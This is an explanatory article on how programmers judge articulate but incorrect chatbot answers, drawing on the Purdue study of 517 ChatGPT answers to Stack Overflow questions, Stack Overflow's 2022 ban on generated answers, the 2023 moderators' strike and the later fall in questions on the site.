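# How programmers judge articulate but incorrect chatbot answers

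## Programming answers and the ways to judge them

Programmers regularly need to find out why code fails, how to do something in an unfamiliar language, or what a technical term means. Before 2022, many asked such questions on public websites where other programmers reply. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year, many have asked chatbots, which answer in prose and code. A chatbot's answer tends to be complete, polite and well ordered, whether or not it is correct. Researchers have therefore studied how programmers judge such answers, which errors they notice, and how good the resulting code is.

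Two studies dominate the discussion. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues at Purdue University checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from the website Stack Overflow and asked 12 programmers to compare some of them with human answers (*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, 2024). They used the free version of ChatGPT, which was then built on the model GPT-3.5. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues at Stanford University gave 47 people security-related programming tasks and let some of them use an assistant built on OpenAI's model Codex. They then compared how secure the code was with how secure its writers believed it to be (*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, 2023). Newer models have long since replaced both GPT-3.5 and Codex.

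### How Stack Overflow works

Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky launched Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, in September 2008. A registered user posts a question with a title, a body and a few tags that give its topic. Other users write answers, and readers vote each answer up or down. An answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. In *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow*, Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues (2026) treat this score as the community's assessment of usefulness and quality.

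The person who asked can also mark one answer as accepted. According to the community's FAQ on Meta Stack Exchange, the mark shows which answer solved the asker's problem or answered the question most thoroughly. It reflects the judgment of one person, who usually did not know the answer before asking. Voters sometimes disagree with that choice. The site awards a badge called Populist for an answer that gets more than double the score of an accepted answer that scored above 10, and Stack Overflow (2026) counted 21 people who earned one in February 2026.

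Votes have their own distortions. In Joel on Software's *Stack Overflow Launches* (2008), Spolsky wrote that voters had promptly pushed up the best answers to most questions during the test period. Within two weeks of that post, the programmer Skeet (2008) pointed out in *New addiction Stack Overflow* that early answers get more readers and votes than later ones whose writers may have done a lot of research. For most of the site's history, users also needed 15 reputation points, earned by contributing, to vote an answer up and 125 to vote one down. Stack Overflow (2025) has since given newcomers a supply of "free votes".

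Comments and edits probably matter more for catching errors. Any reader with commenting rights can point out under an answer that it fails in some case, and the answerer or someone else can then fix it. *RAG-Reflect* (2026) gives an example of a comment that led to an update of an already accepted answer, and notes that the site keeps every version of a post, with the time and author of each change. Users with at least 2,000 reputation points can edit other people's posts directly. Everyone else can suggest an edit, which takes effect after two reviewers approve it and disappears after two reject it. Shanto and colleagues collected 3.9 million suggested edits up to May 2023, of which reviewers had accepted about 84%. They read a random sample of 690 rejected edits and found that about a quarter would have introduced something incorrect or harmful. Reviewers therefore stop some bad changes,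 but we can't tell from rejected edits how many they let through.

*The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) found that just over half of the questions across Stack Exchange, the network of sites that includes Stack Overflow, had no more than one answer. About 10% had none, and another 42% had only one. The median wait for a first answer was 2.77 hours, and askers in technical communities accepted an answer 59% of the time. Human answers can also be wrong, or become outdated as languages and libraries change. *On Using Stack Overflow Comment-Edit Pairs to recommend code maintenance changes* (2020) cites earlier work that found many outdated, buggy and incorrect answers on Stack Overflow. An accepted answer is therefore a convenient but fallible standard of comparison for a chatbot's answer.

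### Asking a chatbot instead

Someone who asks a chatbot gets one answer within seconds, and nobody else sees it. The answer has no score, comments or history of corrections. If the asker finds an error, there is no shared page on which to record it, so the next person with the same question doesn't benefit. The asker has to do all the checking, despite not having known the answer beforehand.

Chatbots also have advantages over Stack Overflow. A chatbot works from the asker's own code, whereas a Stack Overflow reader often has to adapt an answer to someone else's problem. It answers follow-up questions immediately. Its replies are also polite, which matters because novices on Stack Overflow often met arrogant and rude comments that discouraged them from asking, according to earlier research cited by Kabir and colleagues.

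The two ways of asking have also begun to mix. Stack Overflow now runs its own chatbot, AI Assist, and in *Community products roadmap update November 2025* (2025) the company promised summaries with "a clear path to community-validated answers". A few months later it moved the cards that show an answer's sources to the bottom of the response, to give the answer priority. People also use both. In the site's 2025 survey of developers, as reported in Computing's *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies “trust gap” in AI development tools*, 35% said they turned to Stack Overflow after trouble with an AI-generated answer.

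A chatbot differs from a code assistant, a tool such as GitHub Copilot that writes or completes code inside the programmer's working environment. A programmer using a code assistant might type the first line of a function (a named piece of code that takes input and returns a result) and get the rest as a suggestion, but might ask a chatbot what a data type is for or what an error message means. The distinction matters when reading the evidence because a chatbot's prose can persuade in a way that a bare line of suggested code cannot. The two kinds of tool overlap more than they did in 2022, because many assistants now have a chat window and some products work as agents that edit files and run tests by themselves. Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2026 survey used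 coding assistants or agents, and 62% used general-purpose chatbots. These respondents chose to take part, as Our World in Data (2026) points out, so they are not a random sample of developers.

### Correct, comprehensive, readable, preferred

Readers who call an answer "good" may mean any of four things, and much of the confusion about this research comes from failing to distinguish them.

Kabir and colleagues counted an answer as incorrect if it contained a single error of any of these four kinds: factual (a false statement about how something works), conceptual (a misunderstanding of the question), code (an example that doesn't work or doesn't produce the desired output) or terminological (a wrong technical word). Any error rate based on this strict standard counts an answer with one misused term the same as an answer whose code does nothing useful. An answer could still be correct if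 it differed from the accepted human answer, because most programming problems have several valid solutions.

An answer is comprehensive if it addresses every part of the question and gives a complete solution, though that solution can still be wrong. An answer is verbose if it contains material the asker doesn't need, such as a restatement of the question. A verbose answer can be long without being comprehensive, because it may still leave part of the question unanswered.

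An answer reads well when its order is clear, its sentences are plain, and its tone is confident and friendly. In a human answer, these features may give some hint of the writer's care or expertise. They are a much weaker hint in a chatbot's answer, because a language model produces them without extra effort.

Finally, preferences vary between readers even when the content is sound. *Improving Quality of a Post's Set of Answers in Stack Overflow* (2020) observes that some readers prefer a brief answer to a highly detailed one because it solves their problem faster. A study that shows people pairs of answers can report a preference share, the share of comparisons in which they chose one source over the other. The overlook rate is a separate figure, the share of incorrect answers that readers failed to identify as incorrect. Neither figure can replace the other, because a reader may spot a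 mistake and still choose the answer as the better starting point, or miss the mistake and choose the other answer because it is shorter.

### An invented example

Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks a chatbot how to compute a product's average rating in the programming language Python. The answer contains this function:

```python
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
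```

The accompanying text explains that the function adds up the ratings and divides the total by the number of ratings. It shows that ratings of 4, 5 and 3 give an average of 4. It ends by assuring the owner that the function works for any list of numbers.

That assurance is false. A new product with no ratings yet has an empty list, so the code divides by zero and Python stops with an error. The answer is therefore incorrect by the definition above, even though it reads well and seems to cover the whole question, and the owner might well prefer it to a terse reply from a stranger.

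Whether the owner finds out depends on the check.

- **Reading** the answer may not help a beginner, since the explanation matches the code step by step. An experienced programmer sees a division and wonders when the divisor could be zero.
- **Running** the code on the example gives 4, as promised. This check is worse than useless here: it leaves the fault in place and makes the owner more confident.
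- **Testing**, in the sense of trying inputs chosen to cause trouble, exposes the fault immediately, provided that somebody thinks of an empty list. Tools that generate many inputs automatically may hit on it without anybody thinking of it.
- **Asking an expert** would probably expose it too, and would raise a further question about what the shop should display for an unrated product.

Whether code is correct depends on what it is for, and running it cannot show its purpose. Suppose the owner asks the chatbot for a repair and gets a version that returns 0 for an empty list. The error message is gone and a test for crashes passes, but every new product now appears on the page as the worst in the shop. An expert might even defend the original function, arguing that an empty list has no average and the function should therefore produce an error.

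On Stack Overflow, another reader could have commented that the answer fails on an empty list. In a private chatbot conversation, the programmer could get the same warning by asking about empty lists, but someone who knew to ask would have little need for it.

### Security and confidence

The shop example concerns functional correctness, or whether code does what the programmer asked on ordinary inputs. Developers of code-writing models have traditionally measured this. Perry and colleagues describe the usual method, in which a model completes problems from a fixed collection, such as the general Python exercises in HumanEval, and evaluators run tests on its code.

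Security is a different property. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker misuse code, and code can have one while working perfectly for everyone else. Suppose the same shop has a search page that takes the name a customer types and pastes it unchanged into a database command. A customer or tester who types "Lee" sees Lee's orders. If an attacker types a quotation mark followed by a fragment of the database's language, the database treats that fragment as part of the command, and the page may list everybody's orders. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language used to write such commands. Someone writing tests from the shop's requirements would have no reason to include such an input, so passing every test is little evidence that the page is secure.

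Insecure code predates AI. Perry and colleagues cite an earlier study of Android apps that found 15.4% contained code copied directly from Stack Overflow, and 97.9% of those had vulnerabilities. Automatic scanners that inspect code without running it catch some flaws, but they mostly look for implementation mistakes. Perry and colleagues also cite a study of a secure-programming contest, which found that vulnerabilities were more likely to come from misunderstood security concepts than from such mistakes. In the Stanford study, two raters graded every solution by hand, with separate grades for correctness and security.

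The programmer's confidence is a third matter, because it is a belief about the code rather than a property of it. Overconfidence means believing one's code or judgement to be better than it is. Since high confidence may be justified, a researcher can detect overconfidence only by comparing the programmer's own estimate with an independent grade for the same work. Confidence also affects what the programmer does next. A programmer who has doubts about a vulnerable search page may ask a colleague to look at it, while one who feels sure of the same page will probably put it online.

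### What running the code can settle

Programming is a good field for studying persuasive wrong answers because much of an answer can be tested. A programmer can paste a function into a file and see within seconds whether it crashes, and a researcher can do the same with hundreds of answers. Stack Overflow also provides many real questions with human answers for comparison. By 2020 it held about 28 million answers, of which askers had accepted 9.6 million, according to *Improving Quality of a Post's Set of Answers in Stack Overflow*. If readers miss errors in programming, where answers are easy to check, they probably do no better in fields where checking is harder, such as medicine. This is an inference, however, and programmers may have habits of checking that other people lack.

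How well a programmer can judge an answer by running code depends on the type of question. Kabir and colleagues sorted their questions into three types: debugging (why does this code fail?), how-to (how do I do this?) and conceptual (what does this mean, or how do these things differ?). For a debugging question, the programmer can check whether the original failure goes away. A how-to answer usually includes code to try. A conceptual answer may contain nothing to run, so the reader has to rely on documentation, prior knowledge or somebody else's opinion.

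Advice is even harder to judge. For years Stack Overflow closed questions that depended on preference or had no single accepted solution, and it didn't let all users ask them until February 2026. A programmer who asks a chatbot whether to build a system as one program or several smaller ones will get a fluent reply, but may not find out for a year whether it was bad advice. Even then, the programmer won't know how the other choice would have turned out.

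## Why Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers

On 5 December 2022, five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Stack Overflow's moderators banned answers generated with it. Most moderators are volunteers elected by other users. They called the ban temporary, and according to The Decoder's *Stack Overflow bans ChatGPT posts for incorrect content*, it covered every part of the site except the "about me" texts in user accounts.

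The moderators' main complaint was accuracy. In their announcement, which Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quotes, they wrote that ChatGPT's average rate of correct answers was "too low" and that posting its answers was "substantially harmful" to people looking for correct ones. They based this judgement on a few days of reading posts, before the Purdue team's systematic count.

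Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers because they were often wrong but looked plausible, took almost no effort to make, and in many cases came from people who had no expertise or did not want to check them first. A low rate of correct answers would hardly explain the ban by itself, since people have always posted wrong answers on the site. ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform* quotes the moderators as saying there were "thousands" of these answers. The moderators explained that often only a detailed read by someone who knew the subject could show that an answer was bad, and the volunteers who did that reading could not keep up.

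*OpenAI's ChatGPT Banned From Coding Q&A Forum Stack Overflow for Wrong Answers* (2022) reports that the moderators therefore decided to deal with "users, rather than individual posts". They would sanction anyone they believed had used ChatGPT after the announcement, even if the post was otherwise acceptable. Proving each answer wrong would have required the detailed reading that moderators had no time for, although the policy seems harsh on correct answers.

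Later help pages added reasons that have less to do with volume. Stack Exchange's *Proposed changes to Help Center articles* (2024) includes a template that staff adapted from Stack Overflow's own article. The template says that askers expect an answer that a human has written and vetted. It warns that chatbots may overlook security, pad their answers with needless explanation, invent information and cite sources that don't exist. It also argues that anyone who wants a chatbot's answer can get one elsewhere, which could justify the ban even if the answers became reliable.

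### How readers check an answer together

An answer on Stack Overflow appears as soon as its author posts it, and most of the checking happens afterwards. Suppose someone posts the averaging function from the online shop example. One reader runs the example, sees it work and votes the answer up. Another finds that the function fails on an empty list, votes the answer down and explains why in a comment. The author then adds a line to handle the empty list, or another user edits the answer, and later readers see the corrected version.

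All of this depends on the second reader, who knew enough to doubt the answer and had time to test it. When plausible answers arrive faster than such people can read them, some answers never get a careful reading or the comment that would have led to a correction. Readers who only glance at an answer, or run its example once, can still vote it up, so its score increasingly reflects how good it looks.

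Suppose, for illustration, that carefully checking an answer takes ten minutes. If writing a detailed answer used to take half an hour, one checker could keep up with three authors. Pasting in a chatbot's reply takes perhaps a minute, so answers can now outpace checking quickly, and it would take ten checkers to keep up with one poster.

Answers on Stack Exchange also tend to be revised more by their authors than by other people. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, examined edits on 170 sites in the network, excluding Stack Overflow. On the median site, authors revised 27% of their answers within 30 days of posting, while other people revised 6%. If Stack Overflow is similar, it relies heavily on authors to fix their own mistakes. An author who pasted in a chatbot's answer without understanding it would struggle to do this, except by taking the criticism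 back to the chatbot.

### Identifying generated answers

To enforce the ban, moderators had to decide which answers came from ChatGPT. They and other users looked at writing style and at how quickly somebody posted. Some used detectors, which are programs that estimate from the wording whether a language model wrote a text. On 29 May 2023, the company that runs Stack Overflow told moderators to stop relying on all of these methods. The full instruction later appeared on Meta Stack Exchange.

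Staff had run detectors on posts written before ChatGPT existed, so every positive result was a mistake. The detectors flagged 32% of these posts, give or take 6 percentage points. Counting a post as generated when either of two detectors flagged it raised the error rate to around 50%. Requiring several detectors to agree lowered it to about 12%, which the company still considered too high.

These are error rates among human posts, so they aren't enough to work out what share of the accused were innocent. If 100 of 1,000 posts came from ChatGPT and a detector caught all 100, it would also flag 32% of the 900 human posts, or 288, and about three-quarters of its accusations would be false. If moderators ran the same detector only on posts that already looked suspicious, and 800 of 1,000 came from ChatGPT, it would wrongly flag 64 of the 200 human posts, and about 7% of its accusations would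 be false. The company's test can't show which case was closer to what moderators were doing.

The company also worried about bias. Earlier research had found that detectors misclassified roughly 45% to 80% of writing by non-native English speakers. Staff could not see users' native languages, so they compared countries. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for ChatGPT use as expected from their share of participation. The ratio was 1.75 for India and 0.6 for the United States. One commenter objected that people in some countries might simply use ChatGPT more, which would also fit the figures.

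From then on, moderators could accept only a freely given admission as evidence that an answer came from ChatGPT. Text obviously pasted from ChatGPT, such as a mention of its knowledge cutoff date, counted as an admission. Moderators could still suspend someone for posting many poor answers, but they had to base the suspension on the quality of the answers, which meant reading them.

### The moderators' strike

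The company gave the public only a shortened version of this instruction, and moderators could not share the full one. On 5 June 2023, many of them stopped work. According to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023), well over 1,100 people had signed the strikers' open letter by 9 June, including more than 100 of the network's 538 official moderators. Philippe Beaudette, the company's vice president of community, described them as a small number, 22%. A representative of the strikers replied that they included most of the network's most active moderation teams.

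The strikers objected that the new rules let nearly all generated answers stand, and also to how the company had made them. A few years earlier, after another dispute, the company had agreed to consult moderators before changing policies they would have to enforce. jlericson (2023) argued in *Why I'm signing the Stack Overflow strike letter* that the company's instruction to moderators violated the intent of that agreement, even if it didn't violate the wording.

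The strike also took a community-run system for catching spam offline for its duration, and one user on Meta Stack Exchange reported noticeably more spam during those months.

Negotiators reached an agreement on 2 August. The company withdrew the May instruction, and Beaudette apologized to moderators who had felt accused of racism. The interim policy let moderators act on one strong sign that an answer was AI-generated, or on several weak ones, but they had to be able to explain the decision if staff asked. The moderators wanted the list of signs kept secret so that posters could not learn to avoid them. One moderator called the signs common sense and said things were mostly back to how they had been, apart from the length of suspensions. A large backlog of reports remained.

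### The policy since the strike

The temporary ban became a lasting one. In February 2024 the company set a default policy for the rest of the network that lets users post generated content if they say where it came from. Staff listed 27 sites, including Mathematics and Super User, that forbade it altogether. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, a preprint from September 2026, Han, Kim and colleagues still treat Stack Overflow's ban as applying to the posts they studied, which run to late 2025, though they call it "imperfectly enforced". The company has meanwhile moved towards generated answers. Besides the AI Assist chatbot, it has tried out an "Answer Assistant" on other Stack Exchange sites to reduce the number of unanswered questions, as DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* reports.

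It is hard to say how well the ban worked. *Unraveling the Impact*, which compared Stack Overflow with Reddit, found that Stack Overflow's answers received more upvotes after the ban, while users posted less and fewer newcomers contributed. But the ban came only five days after ChatGPT's release, so some of the drop in posting may have come from people switching to ChatGPT. The study uses evidence from Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT and an experiment with 440 participants to try to separate the two effects.

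Liu looked for traces of generated text instead. Across the 170 other sites, use of a set of 56 words that language models favor too heavily rose about 14% above its earlier trend, while the fastest-rising of 1,000 comparable lists of ordinary words rose about 7%. So chatbots probably shaped some answers on the network at a time when many sites had banned them. But Liu had no record of which sites had bans, and people may have picked up the vocabulary without pasting generated text.

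### The fall in activity

Stack Overflow was shrinking before ChatGPT's release. Between 2016 and 2022, new posts (questions and answers) fell from roughly 110,000 a week to 60,000. In the six months after the release, they fell to about 40,000 a week.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) gives the best estimate of how much of that drop was due to ChatGPT. The researchers compared Stack Overflow with four sites whose users had less reason or less opportunity to switch. Two were programming sites, in Russian and Chinese, for countries where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. The other two covered advanced mathematics, at which the free ChatGPT of the time was poor. Subtracting the change on these sites from the change on Stack Overflow removes seasonal swings and other influences that affected them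 all. The remaining fall averaged 15% over the six months and reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. The researchers consider 25% a lower bound, since ChatGPT probably drew some people away from the comparison sites too. Questions alone fell by about 10% on average, though the evidence for this was weaker.

This method no longer works for later years, because chatbots have since improved at mathematics and spread to Russia and China. Only raw counts remain. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives these from the site's public database:

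| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The monthly number of new questions has fallen by about 99% since ChatGPT's release. The true fall is probably a little steeper, because the database leaves out deleted questions, and moderators and users have had longer to delete old ones. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gives a lower count of 3,862 for December 2025. An early count that missed the last days of the month would explain the difference.

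Many users blame Stack Overflow's decline on hostile moderation. Techzine's *What does the drought at Stack Overflow teach us?* quotes a complaint that moderators shut down discussion by marking questions as duplicates of old ones. Hostile moderation may well have contributed to the long decline before 2022, but it doesn't explain why the decline sped up sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's release, or why it was steeper for widely used programming languages, on which ChatGPT had more training data. Code assistants also contributed to the later collapse.

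The company disputes that question counts are a good measure of the site's health. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company's senior vice president of community as saying that predictions of the site's demise "confuse a change in how people access knowledge" with the knowledge disappearing. People can read old answers without asking anything new, but reading alone doesn't correct any errors in them.

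### Who is left to correct answers

In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow lost posts from experienced users, who could check answers, as well as from beginners. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that, relative to comparison sites, posts fell by about 15% among people with more than 100 earlier posts, by just over a fifth among those with 1 to 100, and by about 8% among first-time posters. Among the more experienced users, answers fell more than questions, possibly because a smaller audience made answering less rewarding. Burtch and colleagues instead found a sharp drop among new users, so it is less certain which group left fastest.

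The remaining questions also need more expertise. Han and colleagues used an AI system to grade a sample of 54,600 questions about Python. The share graded as advanced rose from 15% before ChatGPT to about 54% three years later, while the share graded as basic fell from a third to under 7%. But the site now gets far fewer questions overall, and if Python questions fell at the same rate, the number of advanced ones dropped by roughly 85%.

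Nobody in these studies counted the people who check answers. There are also fewer new answers to check, so each may get as much attention as before. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues saw no real change in the votes that posts received in the first six months. Old answers are a bigger worry, because someone who still visits the site has to notice when one stops working.

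## What was wrong with 517 ChatGPT answers

In 2023 Kabir and colleagues labelled the faults in each sentence of ChatGPT's answers to their 517 Stack Overflow questions. This took about 216 hours, or 25 minutes per answer. They judged 52% of the answers incorrect.

### Choosing the questions

The questions came from Stack Overflow's public data dump of March 2023. Each had an accepted answer, so the researchers could compare ChatGPT's answer with a human one of reasonable quality.

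They wanted to know whether ChatGPT did better on some kinds of questions than others, so they sampled questions by popularity, age and type. They took questions from the most-viewed 10% (28,750 views on average), the middle (905) and the least-viewed 10% (42). They divided each group into questions posted before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and then into debugging, how-to and conceptual questions. They used a program to guess each question's type from its title, but it was right only 78% of the time, so they checked its guesses by hand and removed the misclassified questions. The final sample had 266 older and 251 newer questions, with between 165 and 179 in each popularity group and each type.

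Groups of similar size are good for comparisons, but they make the sample quite unlike Stack Overflow as a whole. Almost half of the sampled questions were at most four months old, though people had been posting questions on the site for 14 years.

### Labelling the answers

Two of the researchers did the labelling. They compared each ChatGPT answer with the accepted one and also consulted official documentation, tutorials and blog posts. To see whether they were applying the labels in the same way, they labelled some answers independently and calculated Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for lucky matches:

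kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the labellers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Their first attempt, on 20 answers, gave 0.45. If chance alone would have produced 50% agreement, they agreed on about 73% of labels. They discussed the disagreements, merged or redefined some labels, and reached 0.79 when they relabelled 10 of those answers. On 20 new answers, with the list down to 19 labels, they reached 0.83, or about 92% agreement on the same assumption.

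They then split the remaining answers between them and worked separately. The 0.83 was therefore calculated from 20 answers, and only one person judged each of the other 470 or so. That figure also pools all the labels, so we don't know how often the two agreed on whether an answer was correct. Both knew that ChatGPT had written every answer they were labelling.

They don't seem to have marked answers wrong just for differing from the accepted one, though. They judged 48% of ChatGPT's answers correct but only 22% consistent with the human answer, so at least 26%, more than half of the correct ones, were correct but different. Some fixed the same bug with another library, for example.

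### Wrong, long and mostly complete

Besides the 52% that were incorrect, Kabir and colleagues found that 77% of the answers were verbose and 65% were comprehensive. (The 2023 preprint counts 248 correct and 259 incorrect answers, which add up to only 507. The second number is probably a misprint for 269, which would give both the right total and 52%.)

At least 17% of the answers covered the whole question but still contained an error. This minimum assumes that every correct answer was also comprehensive, so the real share is probably higher.

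ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks), about 25% more than the human average of 214. The human answers varied far more in length, with a standard deviation of 246 tokens against ChatGPT's 88. A spread that large relative to the average usually means many short answers and a few very long ones, so the typical human answer was probably well under 214 tokens.

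The most common padding was repetition, which affected 46% of the verbose answers. Another 33% included unnecessary background, and 22% included irrelevant material. One user listed three ways to check whether a variable exists in JavaScript and asked which was best. The accepted answer named one of them and gave a short example. ChatGPT discussed the merits of all three, said that the choice depended on the situation, and added another method for a related problem.

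Kabir and colleagues print this answer as an example of verbosity, but it also contains a factual error. ChatGPT claimed that the simplest check, `if (elem)`, succeeds when the variable holds zero or an empty string. It fails for both, as ChatGPT's previous sentence implied for zero. A reader skimming four paragraphs of sensible-looking advice could easily miss the error.

### Misunderstood questions and broken logic

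Of the incorrect answers, 54% had a conceptual error, 36% a factual error, 28% a code error and 12% a terminology error. These add up to 130% because some answers had more than one kind of error.

In one conceptual error, ChatGPT misunderstood a person who asked how to use public and private access modifiers, the keywords that control which parts of a program can use a piece of data. It instead explained the benefits of encapsulation, the practice of keeping a component's internal data hidden. Such an explanation could be entirely true and still not teach the person how to use the keywords. Factual errors included invented links and false claims that a function solved a problem. A typical terminology error was the heading "perl", the name of another programming language, above Python code.

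A beginner's question about the language C++ shows how these errors combine. The program had ten storage slots, numbered 0 to 9. It repeatedly asked the user for a slot and a number to put in it, and was supposed to stop if the slot didn't exist. Instead it crashed. Shortened, the two important lines were:

```cpp
if (i >= 0 || i < 10) { myData[i] = v; }   // store the number
if (i < 0 || i >= 10) { return 0; }        // stop the program
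```

The symbol `||` means "or", and every number is either at least 0 or below 10. The first line therefore tries to store a number even in slot 20, and the program can crash before reaching the second line. The accepted answer pointed this out and changed "or" to "and" in the first line.

ChatGPT wrongly identified the second line as the source of the fault. Its answer stated that both halves of the condition are true when `i` is 10, although 10 is not below 0, and changed "or" to "and" in that line. No number is both below 0 and at least 10, so the program could now never stop itself, and the original fault remained. The answer ended by noting that the new condition could not be met, apparently presenting this as an advantage.

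This is also typical of the code errors. Kabir and colleagues sorted them into four kinds:

| Kind of code error | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 48% |
| Wrong or non-existent function or library | 39% |
| Incomplete code | 11% |
| Wrong syntax | 2% |

Syntax is the grammar of a programming language, such as where the brackets go and how to start a loop. ChatGPT rarely broke these rules, probably because they are the same in every program and its training text contained a great many examples of them. Correct logic, however, depends on what the particular program is supposed to do. When debugging, ChatGPT often changed one part of the code when the fault was in another.

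This distribution of errors is unhelpful for programmers. The computer reports a syntax error before the program starts, and a call to a function that doesn't exist will usually produce an error message too. Code with wrong logic often runs without an error message and does the wrong thing.

Kabir and colleagues made a similar distinction between factual and conceptual errors. Researchers were already working on ways to stop models from making things up, but Kabir and colleagues expected these methods to do little for answers based on a misunderstanding of the question. They thought fixing those would take better reasoning.

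### Popular, obscure, old and new questions

ChatGPT did better on popular and older questions:

| Questions | Incorrect | Verbose | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most viewed | 45% | 84% | 64% |
| Average | 54% | 74% | 64% |
| Least viewed | 58% | 72% | 66% |
| Before ChatGPT's release | 47% | 83% | 68% |
| After ChatGPT's release | 58% | 71% | 61% |
| Debugging | 55% | 60% | 63% |
| How-to | 53% | 87% | 67% |
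| Conceptual | 52% | 84% | 64% |

The differences in correctness by popularity and date were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce gaps that large. The differences between debugging, how-to and conceptual questions were not statistically significant.

Kabir and colleagues think that ChatGPT was more often right when its training data contained more about a topic. This fits both results, and it would also explain why the answers to popular questions were wordier, since ChatGPT had more material to include. But the questions that many people look up are common ones, and those may be easier. ChatGPT may also have seen some of the older questions and their accepted answers during training, and so answered partly from memory. The study can't separate these effects.

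An error rate of 45% is still high for the most popular questions on the site. ChatGPT made more mistakes on obscure questions, but about the same share of its answers were comprehensive, so readers could not have used incompleteness as a warning sign.

### Did ChatGPT sound more confident?

To compare how ChatGPT and humans write, Kabir and colleagues analysed the wording of ChatGPT's answers to another 2,000 random questions. They did not grade these answers for correctness, so the comparison can't show whether ChatGPT's wrong answers sounded any different from its right ones.

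They used LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a commercial program that looks up each word of a text in lists for categories such as anger or certainty. The 2015 version has a dictionary of almost 6,400 words, word stems and emoticons, according to its manual, Pennebaker, Boyd and colleagues (2015), in *The Development and Psychometric Properties of LIWC2015*. For each category, Kabir and colleagues calculated a relative difference:

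relative difference = (ChatGPT average − Stack Overflow average) / Stack Overflow average

Suppose that tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 3.00% of the words in human answers and 2.69% in ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's rate would be about 10% lower, since (2.69 − 3.00) / 3.00 = −0.10. At these invented frequencies, a 266-word answer would contain about seven tentative words if ChatGPT wrote it and eight if a human did.

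The actual results included these:

| Category | ChatGPT relative to Stack Overflow |
|---|---|
| Causation words ("because") | +24% |
| Analytic score | +21% |
| Clout score | +13% |
| Certainty words ("always", "never") | −4%, not significant |
| Tentative words ("maybe", "perhaps") | −10% |
| Discrepancy words ("should", "would") | −36% |
| Informal language | −54% |

Kabir and colleagues say the answers had more words related to analytical thinking and clout, and conclude that ChatGPT's style was more confident. But LIWC has no list of clout words. Most of its results are percentages of words, whereas Analytic and Clout are percentile scores calculated from several categories with a formula. Pennebaker and colleagues call these summary scores the program's only "non-transparent dimensions". LIWC's website describes Clout as the social status, confidence or leadership that people display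 in their language, and the research cited there for the score is about pronoun use. An answer with the words "you can do this" might therefore score higher than one with "I had this problem too", even if both writers are equally sure of the solution.

The word lists are easier to interpret, and they support a more modest conclusion. ChatGPT hedged a little less than people, but the study found no sign that it used more words of certainty. Kabir and colleagues did notice phrases like "this will certainly fix it" in its answers. Evidently, either these were too rare to raise the count or people on Stack Overflow used similar words just as often.

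Even these counts are a rough guide to tone. Programmers use "never" and "always" in a technical sense, as in "this loop never ends", and "the file might not exist" is about the file and doesn't express doubt about the answer. A flat statement such as "the function returns the average" contains no certainty words or tentative words, but readers will take it as confident. I think this is the main reason not to give the certainty result much weight either way. Researchers have to ask readers to find out how confident an answer sounds.

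Word lists also miss sarcasm and negation, so Kabir and colleagues classified each answer's sentiment with a separate program, trained on Stack Overflow posts that people had labelled by emotion. It rated 85% of ChatGPT's answers positive, 15% neutral and 0.1% negative. The figures for the human answers were 73%, 26% and 1% (21 of 2,000). So few human answers were negative that the rudeness that put novices off Stack Overflow must have been mostly elsewhere, for instance in comments, which this analysis left out.

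### What the 52% measures

News outlets turned the study's main result into a general error rate. ITPro's headline was "ChatGPT gives wrong answers to programming questions more than 50% of the time". That fairly summarizes the results for these 517 questions, but several features of the study make it a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT misled programmers, even in 2023.

The error rate depends partly on the mix of questions. Nearly everything on Stack Overflow in March 2023 dated from before ChatGPT, so a sample that reflected the age of the site's questions would have had an error rate closer to the 47% for older questions. The sample also left out every question without an accepted answer. Many of those were probably harder or less clear, and including them might have raised the error rate again.

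Another is the strict standard, by which one wrong statement made the whole answer incorrect. This penalizes long answers, since each extra sentence may contain an error, and ChatGPT wrote many unnecessary sentences. Only 12% of the incorrect answers had a terminology error, so accepting those with no other fault would lower the 52% by at most 6 percentage points. But 54% of the incorrect answers, or 28% of the whole sample, had a conceptual error, and an answer based on a misunderstanding of the question is probably of little use. So I'd guess that between 28% and 46% of answers were seriously wrong, though some conceptual errors may have been minor, and a single factual or code error can also ruin an answer.

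A bigger problem is that there is no human error rate to compare with the 52%. Kabir and colleagues used the accepted answers as a reference and did not check them sentence by sentence for errors. If they had, they would surely have found some. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that 58.4% of the obsolete answers they examined were probably already obsolete when posted. Users had later updated only about a fifth of the obsolete answers. These percentages show that wrong answers can stay on the site for a long time, but not how common obsolete answers are, since the percentages cover only those answers.

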